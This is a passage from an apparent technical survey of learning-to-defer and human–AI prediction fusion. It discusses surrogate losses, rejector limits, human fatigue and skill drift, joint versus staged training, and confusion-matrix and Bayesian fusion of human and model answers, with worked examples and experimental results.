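Mozannar and colleagues studied how hard it is to find a good classifier and rejector of this kind. In the easiest version of the problem, there are two classes, and some straight-line classifier and straight-line rejector are guaranteed to make no errors as a pair. For an ordinary classifier with the same guarantee, the standard method of linear programming finds the line quickly. With a rejector, no algorithm with a reasonable running time can always find a pair that does even slightly better than coin-tossing, unless two classes of computational problems,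 NP and RP, are the same, which few computer scientists expect.

The proof uses a person who answers "no" to everything. The system then outputs "yes" only when the rejector keeps the case and the classifier answers "yes", so a perfect system needs two lines with exactly the "yes" cases on the correct side of both. Other researchers had already proved that finding two such lines is hard in the worst case, though real data may be much easier. Mozannar and colleagues also give an exact method, which works on data sets of moderate size but takes too long on large ones.

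They then tested earlier methods on artificial data for which a perfect pair of lines existed. All of them, including the consistent loss of Mozannar and Sontag, failed to get close to zero error. That loss fails because it includes the term −log p(y) even when the person is right. Suppose the system gives 98% to "hand over" and 1% to the correct class on a case the person gets right. This is a good decision, yet its loss is 4.6 because the share of the correct class is so small. The loss on such a case is lowest, at 1.4, when the two shares are 50% each. Training therefore keeps pulling the classifier towards cases that the person already handles.

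Mozannar and colleagues replaced the two terms with one:

−2 · log( p(y) + [h = y] · p(hand over) )

When the person is right, the loss now adds the two shares together. The same decision then has a loss of only 0.02, so the classifier need not fit the case. Whenever the chosen type of model contains a pair that makes no errors, minimising this loss provably finds one, a guarantee called realizable consistency. The guarantee requires finding the true minimum. The hardness result implies that this cannot always be easy, but ordinary training did so in the paper's experiments.

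When no perfect pair existed, the improvement was smaller. On one artificial data set with 1,000 cases, the best possible error was 7.5%. The exact method reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the best earlier loss 21.4%. On real data sets, the new loss was about as good as the best earlier method on each. A classifier trained with the new loss may be very inaccurate on the cases it has learned to leave to the person, so a department whose radiologist is away could not simply let the model answer everything. Mozannar and colleagues offer an optional term that makes the classifier learn from all cases, but using it gives up the guarantee.

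They could not determine whether their loss was also consistent in the original sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that it is. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) then found losses with both guarantees for systems that choose among several experts. For one of these losses, they also bounded how much imperfect training can increase the system's error. With ten classes, two experts and a fully flexible model, the error exceeds the ideal by at most twelve times the amount by which the surrogate loss exceeds its minimum.

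These guarantees have so far made little difference to accuracy. Mao and colleagues compared their losses with earlier ones on four image datasets, using simulated experts who each knew some of the classes, and gained less than one percentage point over the best earlier loss on every dataset. The amount of deferral changed far more. On photographs of house numbers, their system reached 96.1% accuracy and let the model decide 27% of the images, while two earlier losses reached 95.9% and 95.8% with the model deciding 65% and 79%. Hospital staff would notice a difference in workload of that size long before a 0.2-point difference in accuracy. All three losses are consistent, and none penalises the use of an expert's time. On many of these images the model and an expert are probably both almost certain to be right, so a loss that counts only errors hardly distinguishes between using the model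 and deferring.

### What the rejector has to know

Even a perfect training method is limited by the distinctions the rejector can make. Nalisnick and colleagues consider a rejector that sorts cases into groups and has access to the person's average accuracy in each group. They show that it makes the best possible choices if and only if no group mixes cases on which the person is better with cases on which the model is better.

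Suppose a group of 100 scans splits into two halves, and the model is right on 70% of each. The radiologist is right on 90% of the first half and 60% of the second, or 75% overall. A rejector that uses only overall accuracy hands over all 100 scans, and 75 of the answers are right. If it could distinguish the halves, it would hand over the first and leave the second to the model, for 45 + 35 = 80 right answers. If the radiologist were instead right on 75% of the second half, they would be more accurate than the model on both halves, and the rejector could hand over all 100 scans without distinguishing between them.

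The more specialised the person's skill, the finer the groups have to be. A rejector for a radiologist who excels at a few subtle patterns has to recognise those patterns itself. Nalisnick and colleagues observe that, in the extreme, the rejector would have learned so much of what the radiologist knows that the radiologist might no longer be needed.

The rejector also has to take the model's confidence into account. Nalisnick and colleagues recommend giving it the model's output as an input, as Madras and colleagues did. Most later systems leave out this input, though the omission probably matters less when the classifier and the rejector share most of one network.

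Side information can make the requirement impossible to meet. If the two halves of the group look identical on the scan and differ only in what the patient told the radiologist, the rejector cannot separate them, and the system stays at 75 right answers whatever loss it was trained with. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that fusion is more natural when the person has a lot of information that the system lacks.

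Their theorem assumes that the model and the person are both calibrated, and it does not establish how much data a rejector would need. They did not test it on real data, so it shows where errors must arise but not how many occur in a working hospital.

### People who tire

All these results assume that the person's accuracy on a given kind of case stays the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, collect evidence that it often does not. In a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine volunteers in the CIFAR-10 labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions, although all nine had passed its attention checks.

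If the work itself causes tiredness, each case handed to a person makes them slightly worse at every later one. The ideal rule leaves out this effect. The system can then no longer treat cases separately, and it may do better overall by letting the model take a case that a fresh radiologist would handle better, so that the radiologist is less tired for a harder one.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON around this idea. Its rejector takes as input the current image and the number of cases the person has already handled in the session. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out whole sequences of decisions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Here the reward was one point for each correct final answer. Upper and lower limits on the person's share of the cases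 keep coverage near a chosen level.

FALCON was trained and tested only on simulated people. Their accuracy rises during a short warm-up, peaks, and then declines along an S-shaped curve as they tire. Only the cases handed to them add to their fatigue, and they do not recover until the next session. For CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the simulated people started at 70–90% accuracy, peaked at 80–100% and could fall to 40–50%. The model's accuracy was 65%, so they started out more accurate than the model but could become less accurate as they tired.

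Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues found that FALCON was more accurate than the other deferral methods at every level of coverage on all four sets of images they tested. This is good evidence that tracking workload helps when people tire as they do in the simulation. But the other methods did not track workload, and the simulated people in the tests tired according to the same type of formula as those in training. The simulation also leaves out breaks during a session and makes a tired person equally likely to err on easy and hard images.

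### People whose skill drifts

Mou and colleagues instead assume that the person's accuracy changes with the time of day or the position in a session, regardless of how many cases the system hands over. Giving a case to the model does not rest the person, so the ideal rule still applies at each moment, using the person's current accuracy instead of a fixed one.

Their main system uses a recurrent network, a neural network that carries information from one case to the next. Its inputs are the image and whether the person's last checked answer was right. The system gets this feedback only for cases it handed over, and only if someone later establishes the correct answer.

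One experiment simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real volunteers from the CIFAR-10 project. The new system raised joint accuracy over a deferral system that ignored time, from 90.4% to 93.7%, 91.5% to 93.7% and 93.9% to 94.8% for the three simulated experts. A second experiment replayed the volunteers' actual answers in their original order. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last could be due to chance, with only 200 answers per volunteer.

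Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of the session. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about the person's answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered somewhat more when the person departed from the pattern, raising accuracy by up to 0.58 points when the person's own accuracy suddenly dropped. A hospital could therefore get much of the gain from knowing how its readers' accuracy usually varies over the day, without checking every answer as it comes in.

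The evidence for radiology is weaker. Mou and colleagues simulated readers of chest X-rays whose performance changed over a working week, following patterns from a study of tired radiology residents. They exaggerated the changes to make the methods easier to tell apart. They then measured how well the system ranked cases with a finding above cases without one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.79 to 0.84 with the pattern for the general group of residents and from 0.77 to 0.81 with the pattern for the emergency group. The gains would probably be smaller without the exaggeration.

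If the system stops handing cases to a tired person, it gets no more of their answers and cannot detect when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still handing over an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use the running record of correct and incorrect answers to monitor staff.

### Experts the system has never met

A system trained on one radiologist's answers may work poorly with another. Madras and colleagues suggested training on answers from many people, since people often share weaknesses. More recent methods try to adapt to each new expert. L2D-Pop trains on many different experts and learns to adjust its hand-over decisions after seeing a small set of a new expert's answers. EA-L2D uses such a set to estimate the new expert's accuracy on each class. Both need the new expert to first label cases whose correct answers are known, and both assume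 the expert's later work will resemble that sample.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues included both methods in their fatigue tests. On two medical image sets with three or four classes, the methods did only slightly better than systems that did not adapt. On CIFAR-100, EA-L2D did worse than the other methods because counting right and wrong answers class by class does not work well with 100 classes. Both methods were at a disadvantage in these tests, since a small sample of answers cannot show how a person will perform after another hundred cases. The tests do not show how well the methods would do with a new expert whose skill is steady.

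## Training a model for the cases people find hard

A classifier trained to be as accurate as possible by itself may complement a person poorly, because it uses some of its capacity on cases the person would have got right anyway.

A model that is less accurate alone can make a team more accurate if it does well on the cases people find hard. Suppose a person is right on 97% of 700 cases and 60% of another 300. An ordinary model is right on 90% of each group, or 900 cases in total. A specialised model is right on 70% of the first group and 95% of the second, or 775 cases in total. If the person handles the first group and the model handles the second, the team gets 949 cases right with the ordinary model and 964 with the specialised one.

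The advantage disappears if the query cost is high enough. At a query cost of 0.1, the ordinary model should keep every case, because handing over the first group would raise accuracy there by only 0.07. Its utility is then 0.90 per case. The specialised model still needs the person for 700 cases, which lowers its team's utility from 0.964 to 0.894. Developers therefore need to know the query cost before deciding how far to specialise a model.

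Joint training adjusts both the classifier and the rule for when to ask a person, with the aim of improving the team's utility. The classifier's mistakes then count for little on cases the person will decide, so training can give up accuracy on those cases to gain accuracy on the ones people find hard. Staged training cannot make this trade, because it trains the classifier for its own accuracy and only then fits the rule to it.

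### A loss on the blended answer

Wilder and colleagues proposed two joint methods. The first, which they call discriminative, maps each case directly to an answer and a decision about whether to ask the human. During training, r(x) can take any value between 0 and 1, so that the loss changes smoothly as the network changes.

The most direct version would average two losses, one with the person's answer and one without it, weighted by r(x). In practice this often made training unstable. Wilder and colleagues therefore blend the two answers first and compute one loss on the blend. If the system adopts the person's answer whenever it asks, and the loss is the usual logarithmic one, the formula is

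−log( r(x) · [h = y] + (1 − r(x)) · p(y) ) + c · r(x)

where p(y) is the model's probability for the correct class and [h = y] again marks whether the person was right.

Suppose training could raise p(y) on some case from 0.2 to 0.9. In ordinary training, this would lower the loss by 1.5. Here, if the person is right, it lowers the loss by 1.2 when r(x) is 0.1 but by only 0.07 when r(x) is 0.9. If the person is wrong, it still lowers the loss by 1.5, whatever r(x) is. Training therefore concentrates on cases that the model will decide alone and cases that the person gets wrong.

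Once trained, the system needs a yes-or-no rule for asking the person. It asks when r(x) is larger than (1 − r(x)) times the model's highest class probability. At r(x) = 0.4, the system doesn't ask if that probability is 0.9, since 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 is more than 0.4, but it does ask if the probability is 0.6, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 is less than 0.4. When the system asks, the person's answer always has the largest share of the blend.

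This discriminative method worked better when it simply adopted the person's answer, so it hands cases over at run time. Wilder and colleagues suggest that the person's answer is often right anyway and that a separate model for combining the answers only adds unnecessary parameters. On a two-class task with bare labels, even an ideal way of combining them would rarely help. It could have helped on the five-class galaxy task, but 10,000 training cases may have been too few to learn when to overrule a volunteer.

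### Estimating what a reply is worth

The second method estimates the value of information, meaning how much a person's reply would raise the team's expected utility. It uses three neural networks. One predicts the correct class from the case, another predicts the person's reply from the case, and the third predicts the correct class from both the case and the reply. Each has a calibration layer that corrects its probabilities with an S-shaped curve. The calculation treats these probabilities as expected rates of success, so it would be misleading without the correction.

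Suppose the first network gives a slide a 30% chance of showing cancer. Without asking the pathologist, the best answer is "no cancer", with an expected utility of 0.7. The second network predicts that the pathologist will say "cancer" with probability 25% and "no cancer" with probability 75%. According to the third network, either reply would be right 90% of the time. The expected utility after asking is therefore 0.9 minus the query cost. If the query cost is 0.1, this is 0.8, which is higher than 0.7, so the system asks the pathologist.

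In the staged version, each network learns its own prediction task. Joint training has to send corrections back through the whole calculation, which is impossible if the calculation contains abrupt choices. Wilder and colleagues therefore replace each choice of a best answer with a weighted average that favours answers with higher utility, and replace the decision to ask with a fraction that grows with the advantage of asking. For the slide above, the softened utilities are about 0.65 with a query and 0.54 without, before the query cost, and the fraction is 0.53. The case is therefore nearly an even choice during training, although the final rule clearly favours asking.

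The fraction then sets the weights for blending the answers of the third and first networks. Training adjusts all three networks at once to reduce the loss on this blend plus the query cost. The calibration layers stay fixed during these steps and are refitted at regular intervals. Unlike the discriminative method, this one still combines the reply with the evidence in the case.

### Galaxies and lymph nodes

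Wilder and colleagues tested both methods on two tasks. The first was to sort galaxy images from Galaxy Zoo, a volunteer classification project, into five classes, with 10,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing. The second was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using slides from the CAMELYON16 competition. The competition supplied only 127 slides that a panel of pathologists had read under realistic time pressure. They took the human answer from this panel and the correct answer from a pathologist who had unlimited time.

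The networks in the team were small. For the slides, an image network first produced a map of cancer probabilities, and the team's networks received only a few features of the map, such as the size of the largest suspicious region. Another 270 slides without panel readings helped pretrain the models.

The table shows how much joint training reduced the value-of-information method's total loss (errors plus query costs) compared with staged training. The average and range cover query costs from 0 to 0.2. A negative figure means that staged training did better.

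| Task | Network | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 1 layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxies | 2 layers, 50 hidden units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Galaxies | 2 layers, 100 hidden units | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% |
| Slides | 1 layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| Slides | 2 layers, 20 hidden units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| Slides | 2 layers, 50 hidden units | 0.0% | 0.0% to 2.3% |
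| Slides, missed cancer counts double | 1 layer | 5.1% | −1.3% to 15.2% |
| Slides, missed cancer counts double | 2 layers, 20 hidden units | 1.9% | −0.8% to 4.9% |
| Slides, missed cancer counts double | 2 layers, 50 hidden units | 1.7% | −0.7% to 2.3% |

Wilder and colleagues conclude that joint training matters most when the model has limited capacity and so can represent only fairly simple patterns. Such a model will inevitably make some errors, and joint training moves them to cases where the person can help. The discriminative results on the slides are consistent with this. Joint training cut the loss by up to 20% with one layer and up to 15% with two layers of 20 units, but tied with staged training at 50 units. On the galaxies, however, the discriminative method gained 10–15% with one layer and 29% with two, so capacity cannot fully explain the gains.

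The gains also grew when a missed cancer counted double. The 50-unit discriminative models, which had tied, now differed by up to 10%. A model too limited to avoid every error benefits more from training that accounts for which errors the person will catch.

The evidence from the slides is weak. Many of the value-of-information differences on the slides were not statistically significant, although those for the discriminative method were, as were the galaxy differences. Wilder and colleagues also trained several joint versions and reported the one with the lowest total loss at each query cost. If they made this choice on the test cases, it would have favoured joint training, particularly with so few slides.

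The slides still show most clearly what joint training does. Using two features, Wilder and colleagues found a group that contained 10% of the slides but over 68% of the pathologists' errors. The staged model was wrong on 29% of this group and the joint model on none. In exchange, the joint model made more errors on another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect. Joint training reduced the total loss by only 2%. Since 10% of 127 slides is about 13, the improvement from 29% to zero is roughly four slides. Wilder and colleagues also chose the group by looking at where the errors fell.

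When classifying galaxies, the jointly trained model queried the volunteers less often about the largest class, which was easy for it to classify, and more often about the classes that were hard for it. On one of those hard classes, it made more errors than the staged model when both worked without the volunteers, but fewer when both worked with them.

### How large the gap can be

These experiments cannot show how much staged training might lose on other tasks. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) bounds this loss for tasks with two classes and unlimited data. It measures a model's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of suitably placed points that a type of model can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, this number is three.

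Let d be the VC dimension of the classifier and e that of the rejector. The gap is how much higher the error of staged training is than that of joint training, for the data and the person that make the difference largest. With the best choice of model types that have these dimensions, the gap lies between two limits:

1 / (d + 1) ≤ gap ≤ e / d

With d = 9 and e = 3, the worst-case loss from staged training is at least 10 percentage points, and well-chosen model types keep it to at most 33 points. With d = 1,000 and e = 10, these bounds fall to about 0.1 points and 1 point. A flexible classifier with a simple rejector therefore need not lose much from staged training, though it may still need a person for some cases.

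The upper limit is less useful for many modern systems. When the classifier and rejector use the same network, they may be equally flexible, in which case the limit is 100 points and excludes no possible gap. The lower limit comes from the least favourable data, so it does not predict the gap on an ordinary task. But in a test on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues found that the advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged the classifier and kept the rejector the same.

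### When human answers are scarce

Joint training has the practical disadvantage of needing the person's answer to every training case. A hospital may have many thousands of scans with confirmed diagnoses but only a few hundred that a particular radiologist has read. Staged training can use all the scans for the classifier and the radiologist's few hundred for the rejector.

In the same CIFAR-10 test, staged training was more accurate than joint training when the expert had labelled only a small part of the data. Training the joint system first on the images without expert answers narrowed the difference but did not remove it. Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training helped most with little data, but every image in their test had an expert answer, so staged training had no additional images to learn from. Which method works better therefore depends on the number of cases without a human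 answer as well as the total number of cases.

Another solution is to choose carefully which cases to show the person. Disagreement on Disagreements, a scheme from Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, starts with many candidate rules for predicting when the person will be wrong. In each round, it asks the person about some of the cases on which the remaining candidates disagree, then discards every candidate that the answers contradict. After several rounds, a surviving rule predicts whether the person would be right on each of a large set of other cases, and joint training uses these predictions in place of real answers.

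In theory, halving the permitted error requires roughly four times as many human answers when cases are chosen at random, but only a roughly fixed number of additional answers with this scheme. The proof assumes that one candidate predicts the person's errors perfectly and that some classifier and rejector together make no errors. A radiologist who gives different answers to the same scan on different days breaks the first assumption. In a simulation, the scheme did need fewer human answers than staged or joint training, but there was only a single input, and the simulated person was always right on one side of a threshold and always wrong on the other.

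### When the record shows only one outcome

Many records contain no correct answer. A lender knows how much profit a loan made at the interest rate it charged, but not what would have happened at another rate. Gao and colleagues adapt joint training to such data. Their system learns a policy, which chooses an action for each case, and a rejector, which they call a router.

People's performance is easy to estimate because the records include the outcomes of their choices. Gao and colleagues use inverse propensity weighting to estimate how a new policy would have done. Suppose staff offered a low rate to 20% of similar applicants. When the system evaluates a policy that always offers the low rate, it counts each of those outcomes five times to make up for the 80% who received something else. Joint training multiplies this estimate by the router's probability of using the policy, so it does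 little to improve the policy on cases that go to people.

The weighting works only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. This is a serious restriction, because side information is one of the main reasons to involve people. If a loan officer offers low rates to applicants who seem reliable in an interview, the records will make low rates look more profitable than they would be if offered to everyone. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that other methods are needed when this assumption fails.

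People must also have tried each action at least occasionally on every kind of case. Where they always choose the same action, Gao and colleagues propose assuming that the alternative would have been worse. This assumption was usually true for posts that moderators judged almost unanimously, where the average reward was 0.478 out of a possible 0.5. But if people are consistently wrong about some kind of case, the system learns their mistake.

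To test the method, Gao and colleagues used classification data with known answers and hid the results of every action except the one chosen. They deducted 0.3 from the reward for each case a person decided. In five comparisons under this setting, joint training produced between 2% and 12% more reward than staged training. Four of the comparisons used simulated people. The fifth used real answers from crowd workers and showed a gain of about 3%.

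The gain from joint training again depended on the size of the model. On the crowd workers' data, a network with two hidden units scored 77.1 with staged training and 79.2 with joint training, while one with eight hidden units scored 86.3 and 86.4. Enlarging the network raised the score several times as much as joint training did. With ResNet-18, a much larger image network, staged and joint training produced the same reward on the human-labelled version of CIFAR-10.

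Gao and colleagues also show that a joint system can do worse than people alone when the cases change. They trained a policy on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, with simulated people who were equally good at both. At a human cost of 0.05, the joint system earned less than half the reward of people working alone. Adding a detector for unfamiliar images restored the lost reward, but only because the detector sent every photograph to a person.

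### Whether the gain survives in larger models

Theory gives a reason to expect joint training to help less with more capable models. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that when the choice of classifier is unrestricted, the best one for a deferral system is the most accurate one. Whenever the system answers a case itself, it should give the most likely class, and an unrestricted classifier can do this on every case without doing worse on others. Joint training can therefore help only if the model, the data or the training method falls short of this ideal.

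Experiments by Montreuil and colleagues suggest that joint training can also help by producing better features for both the classifier and the rejector. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, and simulated eight experts who were each good at a few classes. When the classifier and the rejector shared a small network, joint training reached 95.9% joint accuracy. With separate networks, joint and staged training both reached 95.5%. The shared classifier was also more accurate alone, at 92.0% against 91.3% for the staged one. Their loss does not push the classifier to specialise, so the gain of about 0.4 points came from the better features.

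Joint training can also damage the classifier. Montreuil and colleagues tested an earlier joint loss, proven consistent, on a set of forest records with other models as the experts. The resulting classifier was right on only 35% of cases, compared with 93% for an ordinary classifier, and the system handed every case to the experts.

The chest X-ray experiment of Pugnana and colleagues is closer to current practice, because it adapts an existing network trained on X-rays. When the expert gave a bare label, joint and sequential training performed about the same. When the expert gave graded information, sequential training did worse if the model had to decide at least half the cases alone. Adding a query cost of 0.2 during training raised its accuracy by up to 16% and brought it close to joint training. Their sequential method is already partly joint, because it trains the fused model first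 and then trains the stand-alone model together with the rule for asking. The comparison therefore probably understates what fully staged training would lose.

The largest models may be too expensive to retrain, whatever the effect on accuracy. For this reason, Soen and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and learn only the deferral rule. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) trains neither. It measures the model's uncertainty and chooses an expert using a small sample of each expert's answers. With little data, this matched or beat learned deferral while using up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found practical problems with learned deferral on medical images. Small changes to the cost settings greatly changed how many cases the models deferred, and one model mostly deferred positive images, whether or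 not it was likely to get them wrong.

Fine-tuning is a middle option because it adapts a pretrained model without training one from scratch. *ComplLLM* (2026) fine-tunes language models to find information in a text that would add to what a decision-maker already uses. The model learns to supply this missing information rather than to decide the cases the person finds hard. For a classifier, developers could train the rejector jointly with only the last layer of a large network. The trainable part would then have limited capacity, so the trade-off that Wilder and colleagues exploited could reappear even with a very large model.

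## Fusing a human answer with a model's answer

A developer can combine a person's answer with a finished classifier's output without retraining the classifier, but it is hard to decide how much each should count on a given case. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) points out that a vote with fixed weights between two voters can never improve on both, because the voter with the larger weight always decides the result. Better rules also use the model's probabilities, the person's past mistakes or the person's stated confidence.

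### Using the person's record of mistakes

Kerrigan and colleagues describe the person with a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true class. Let m_j be the model's calibrated probability for class j, and let φ_ij be the share of class-j cases to which the person gives the answer i. If the person answers i, the fused probability of class j is

φ_ij · m_j / (φ_i1 · m_1 + φ_i2 · m_2 + … + φ_iK · m_K)

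where K is the number of classes. This is Bayes' rule, with the model's output as the starting belief and the person's answer as new evidence.

In one of their examples, a person looked at a distorted photograph of a bear and answered "dog". The model, an image network called VGG-19, gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 78%. After fusion, "bear" still had 74%. The other figures in this table are hypothetical, but they lead to the same result:

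| True class | Model's probability | How often the person says "dog" | Product | Fused probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 78% | 4% | 0.0312 | 74% |
| Dog | 1% | 90% | 0.0090 | 21% |
| Each of 14 others | 21% in total | 1% | 0.0021 in total | 5% in total |

The person's answer raises "dog" from 1% to 21%, which is not enough for it to win. If the model had given "dog" 5% and the 14 other classes a total of 17%, "dog" would have won with 58%. The low probabilities that the model assigns to some classes can therefore decide the outcome.

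Kerrigan and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of images labelled by online workers. CIFAR-10H has ten classes, and ImageNet-16H has 16 classes of photographs with four levels of added noise. Both have more than two classes, which matters because a bare label rarely lets fusion beat ideal deferral in two-class tasks. The table shows some of the error rates.

| Images | Model | Person | Model alone | Fused |
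|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-164 | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10H | PreResNet-164 | 4.6% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10H | DenseNet | 4.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet-16H, least noise | VGG-19 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet-16H, most noise | VGG-19 | 39.8% | 22.1% | 19.6% |

Fusion made fewer errors than the person or the model alone in all twelve pairings tested. On CIFAR-10H, it gained almost nothing when the fusion rule used only the model's top class instead of its probabilities.

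Those probabilities also have to be calibrated. An overconfident model's answer overrides the person's too often, while an underconfident model's answer rarely changes the result. When Kerrigan and colleagues changed a model's confidence without changing its top class for any image, the model's own accuracy stayed the same but the fused accuracy changed.

A confusion matrix for 16 classes has 256 entries, which would normally take thousands of human answers to estimate. Kerrigan and colleagues instead start by assuming that the person is about as accurate as the classifier was on its training images and makes every kind of mistake equally often. They then correct the matrix as answers come in. About ten cases with a human answer and a known class were enough to make fusion useful. Ten cases can hardly change most of the 256 entries, so the early gain must come mainly from the model's probabilities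 and a rough idea of the person's accuracy. Another version of the method needs no known classes but more human answers.

Multiplying the two sources of evidence is correct only if the person's and the model's errors are independent given the true class. For example, among photographs of bears, the person must be no more likely to err on the ones the model misclassifies than on the others. The errors were nearly independent on CIFAR-10H but less so on ImageNet-16H, where the dependence grew with the noise. At the lowest noise level, fusion reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 7.2 percentage points for VGG-19 alone to 4.0, but at the highest it increased the gap from 7.3 points to 8.5.

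### Correlated errors and stated confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, drop the assumption of independence and estimate the correlation. In their model, the person and the classifier each have a score for every class, which combines a signal favouring the true class with random noise. The noise may be correlated between the two. The classifier's scores are visible as probabilities. The person's hidden scores determine which class the person picks and whether they report low, medium or high confidence. A statistical procedure then estimates the most probable true class from all the answers.

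The method also shows how much there is to gain. Let s_H and s_M be the strength of the person's and the model's signals relative to the noise, and let ρ be the correlation. The strength of the fused signal is

√( (s_H² + s_M² − 2ρ · s_H · s_M) / (1 − ρ²) )

and a stronger signal always means higher accuracy. Take a two-class task on which the person and the model are each right 80% of the time. According to the formula, fusing their full scores gives an accuracy of 88% if ρ is 0, 84% if it is 0.4 and 82% if it is 0.7.

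These correlations are realistic. Steyvers and colleagues collected human answers and the outputs of five image networks for 4,800 images. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Two people, or two networks, therefore tend to share more mistakes than a person and a network do.

They therefore used a stricter test of complementarity than most researchers. A person paired with a network had to beat both two people and two networks, not just a single person or a single network. Many pairs passed, especially on noisy images. Pairs that included AlexNet, an early and fairly inaccurate network, did not always do better than two people.

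Confidence ratings make a second opinion more useful. If two equally reliable people give different labels without ratings, a fusion rule has no basis for choosing between them. With ratings, it can follow the more confident person, and Steyvers and colleagues found that combining two people's answers this way was more accurate than using one person's. But they had few answers from each person, so they used the same settings for everyone, and the method would therefore give too much weight to someone who reports high confidence too readily.

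### Letting a network learn the rule

A developer can also train a second model to combine both answers into a final one. Wang, Butler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Human-AI Collaborative Multi-modal Multi-rater Learning for Endometriosis Diagnosis*. Their system, HAICOMM, is designed to detect a sign of endometriosis that clinicians find hard to see on MRI scans. One part of the network turns two types of scan into numerical features, another does the same for three clinicians' labels, and a final layer computes the answer from all these features.

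Such a combiner can learn patterns that a confusion matrix cannot represent, such as a clinician being unreliable only on certain kinds of scan, but it needs data to learn them. Kerrigan and colleagues tried logistic regression, a simple learned combiner, and found that it sometimes made slightly fewer errors than their rule but needed far more labelled cases. Wang and colleagues had only 82 labelled pairs of scans, so they first trained the image part on 14,851 unlabelled scans. They report that HAICOMM was more accurate than the clinicians' pooled answers.

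| Method | Assumption about errors | Training cases | Human input for each fused case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion-matrix rule | Independent, given the true class | About ten with a human answer and a known class | A label |
| Bayesian model | Correlated, to a degree the method estimates | Cases with a label, a confidence rating and a known class | A label and a confidence rating |
| Learned combiner | None | Usually many, with human labels and a known or estimated class | One or more labels |

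None of the three saves any human time unless a separate rule limits which cases people see.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Nalisnick and colleagues found that the confusion-matrix rule preserves the model's calibration if the independence assumption holds. That is, when cases are grouped by the model's output, the fused probabilities match the actual frequencies within each group. The best possible learned combiner also preserves calibration, even without that assumption.

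Neither preserves the person's calibration, because a label alone does not show how sure the person was. In a simulation, the best possible combiner had no calibration error across the model's groups. When cases were grouped by the person's private confidence, the error was 9 percentage points if the person and the model had overlapping information and 14 if they had separate information.

The confusion-matrix rule has another problem when the model is very good. Suppose a model uses everything visible in a scan and correctly estimates a 70% chance that it shows an opacity. A radiologist who knows nothing else about the patient looks at the same scan. Across all scans, this radiologist reports an opacity in 85% of those that show one and 15% of those that don't.

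If the radiologist says "no opacity" here, the chance of an opacity is still 70%, because the answer adds no new information. But the rule compares 0.70 × 0.15 with 0.30 × 0.85 and lowers the chance to 29%. It therefore switches to "no opacity", which will be wrong on 70% of such scans. If the radiologist agrees with the model, the rule raises the chance to 93%, when it should stay at 70%. Both errors occur because the rule counts the evidence in the scan twice.

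Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this miscalibration occurs whenever an ideal model shares its information with a person whose answers are informative. With enough past cases, a learned combiner can avoid it by learning that the radiologist's answer makes no difference once the model has given 70%.

They tested the prediction on ImageNet-16H, where the people and the model see the same photograph. They varied VGG-19's confidence in small steps and fused each version with a human label. The best-calibrated version never gave the best fused result. This seems to conflict with Kerrigan and colleagues, who found on the same images that calibration usually helped. It reduced VGG-19's fused error from 7.5% to 6.0% at the lowest noise level, but did not help at the highest, where the errors were most dependent. Both findings can be true if calibration removes most of a network's overconfidence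 but fusion works best when the network is somewhat more or less confident than perfect calibration would make it.

### Why side information reverses the result

Double counting stops if the person and the model use separate evidence. A dermatology classifier might see only a photograph of a skin lesion, while a doctor knows only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. If these facts are independent of the photograph among lesions of the same type, multiplying the two sources of evidence is correct, and a better-calibrated model improves the fused answer.

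Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images with such records. The model saw only the image. They trained other classifiers to play the part of the human, each with different information:

| Simulated human's information | Which version of the model gave the most accurate fusion |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and lesion location only | The best calibrated |
| Image plus these facts | The third-best calibrated |
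| Same image as the model | The worst calibrated |

The results match the theory, but a classifier that knows only age, sex and location is a poor substitute for a dermatologist. Real doctors usually see the image too, so they are closer to the middle row.

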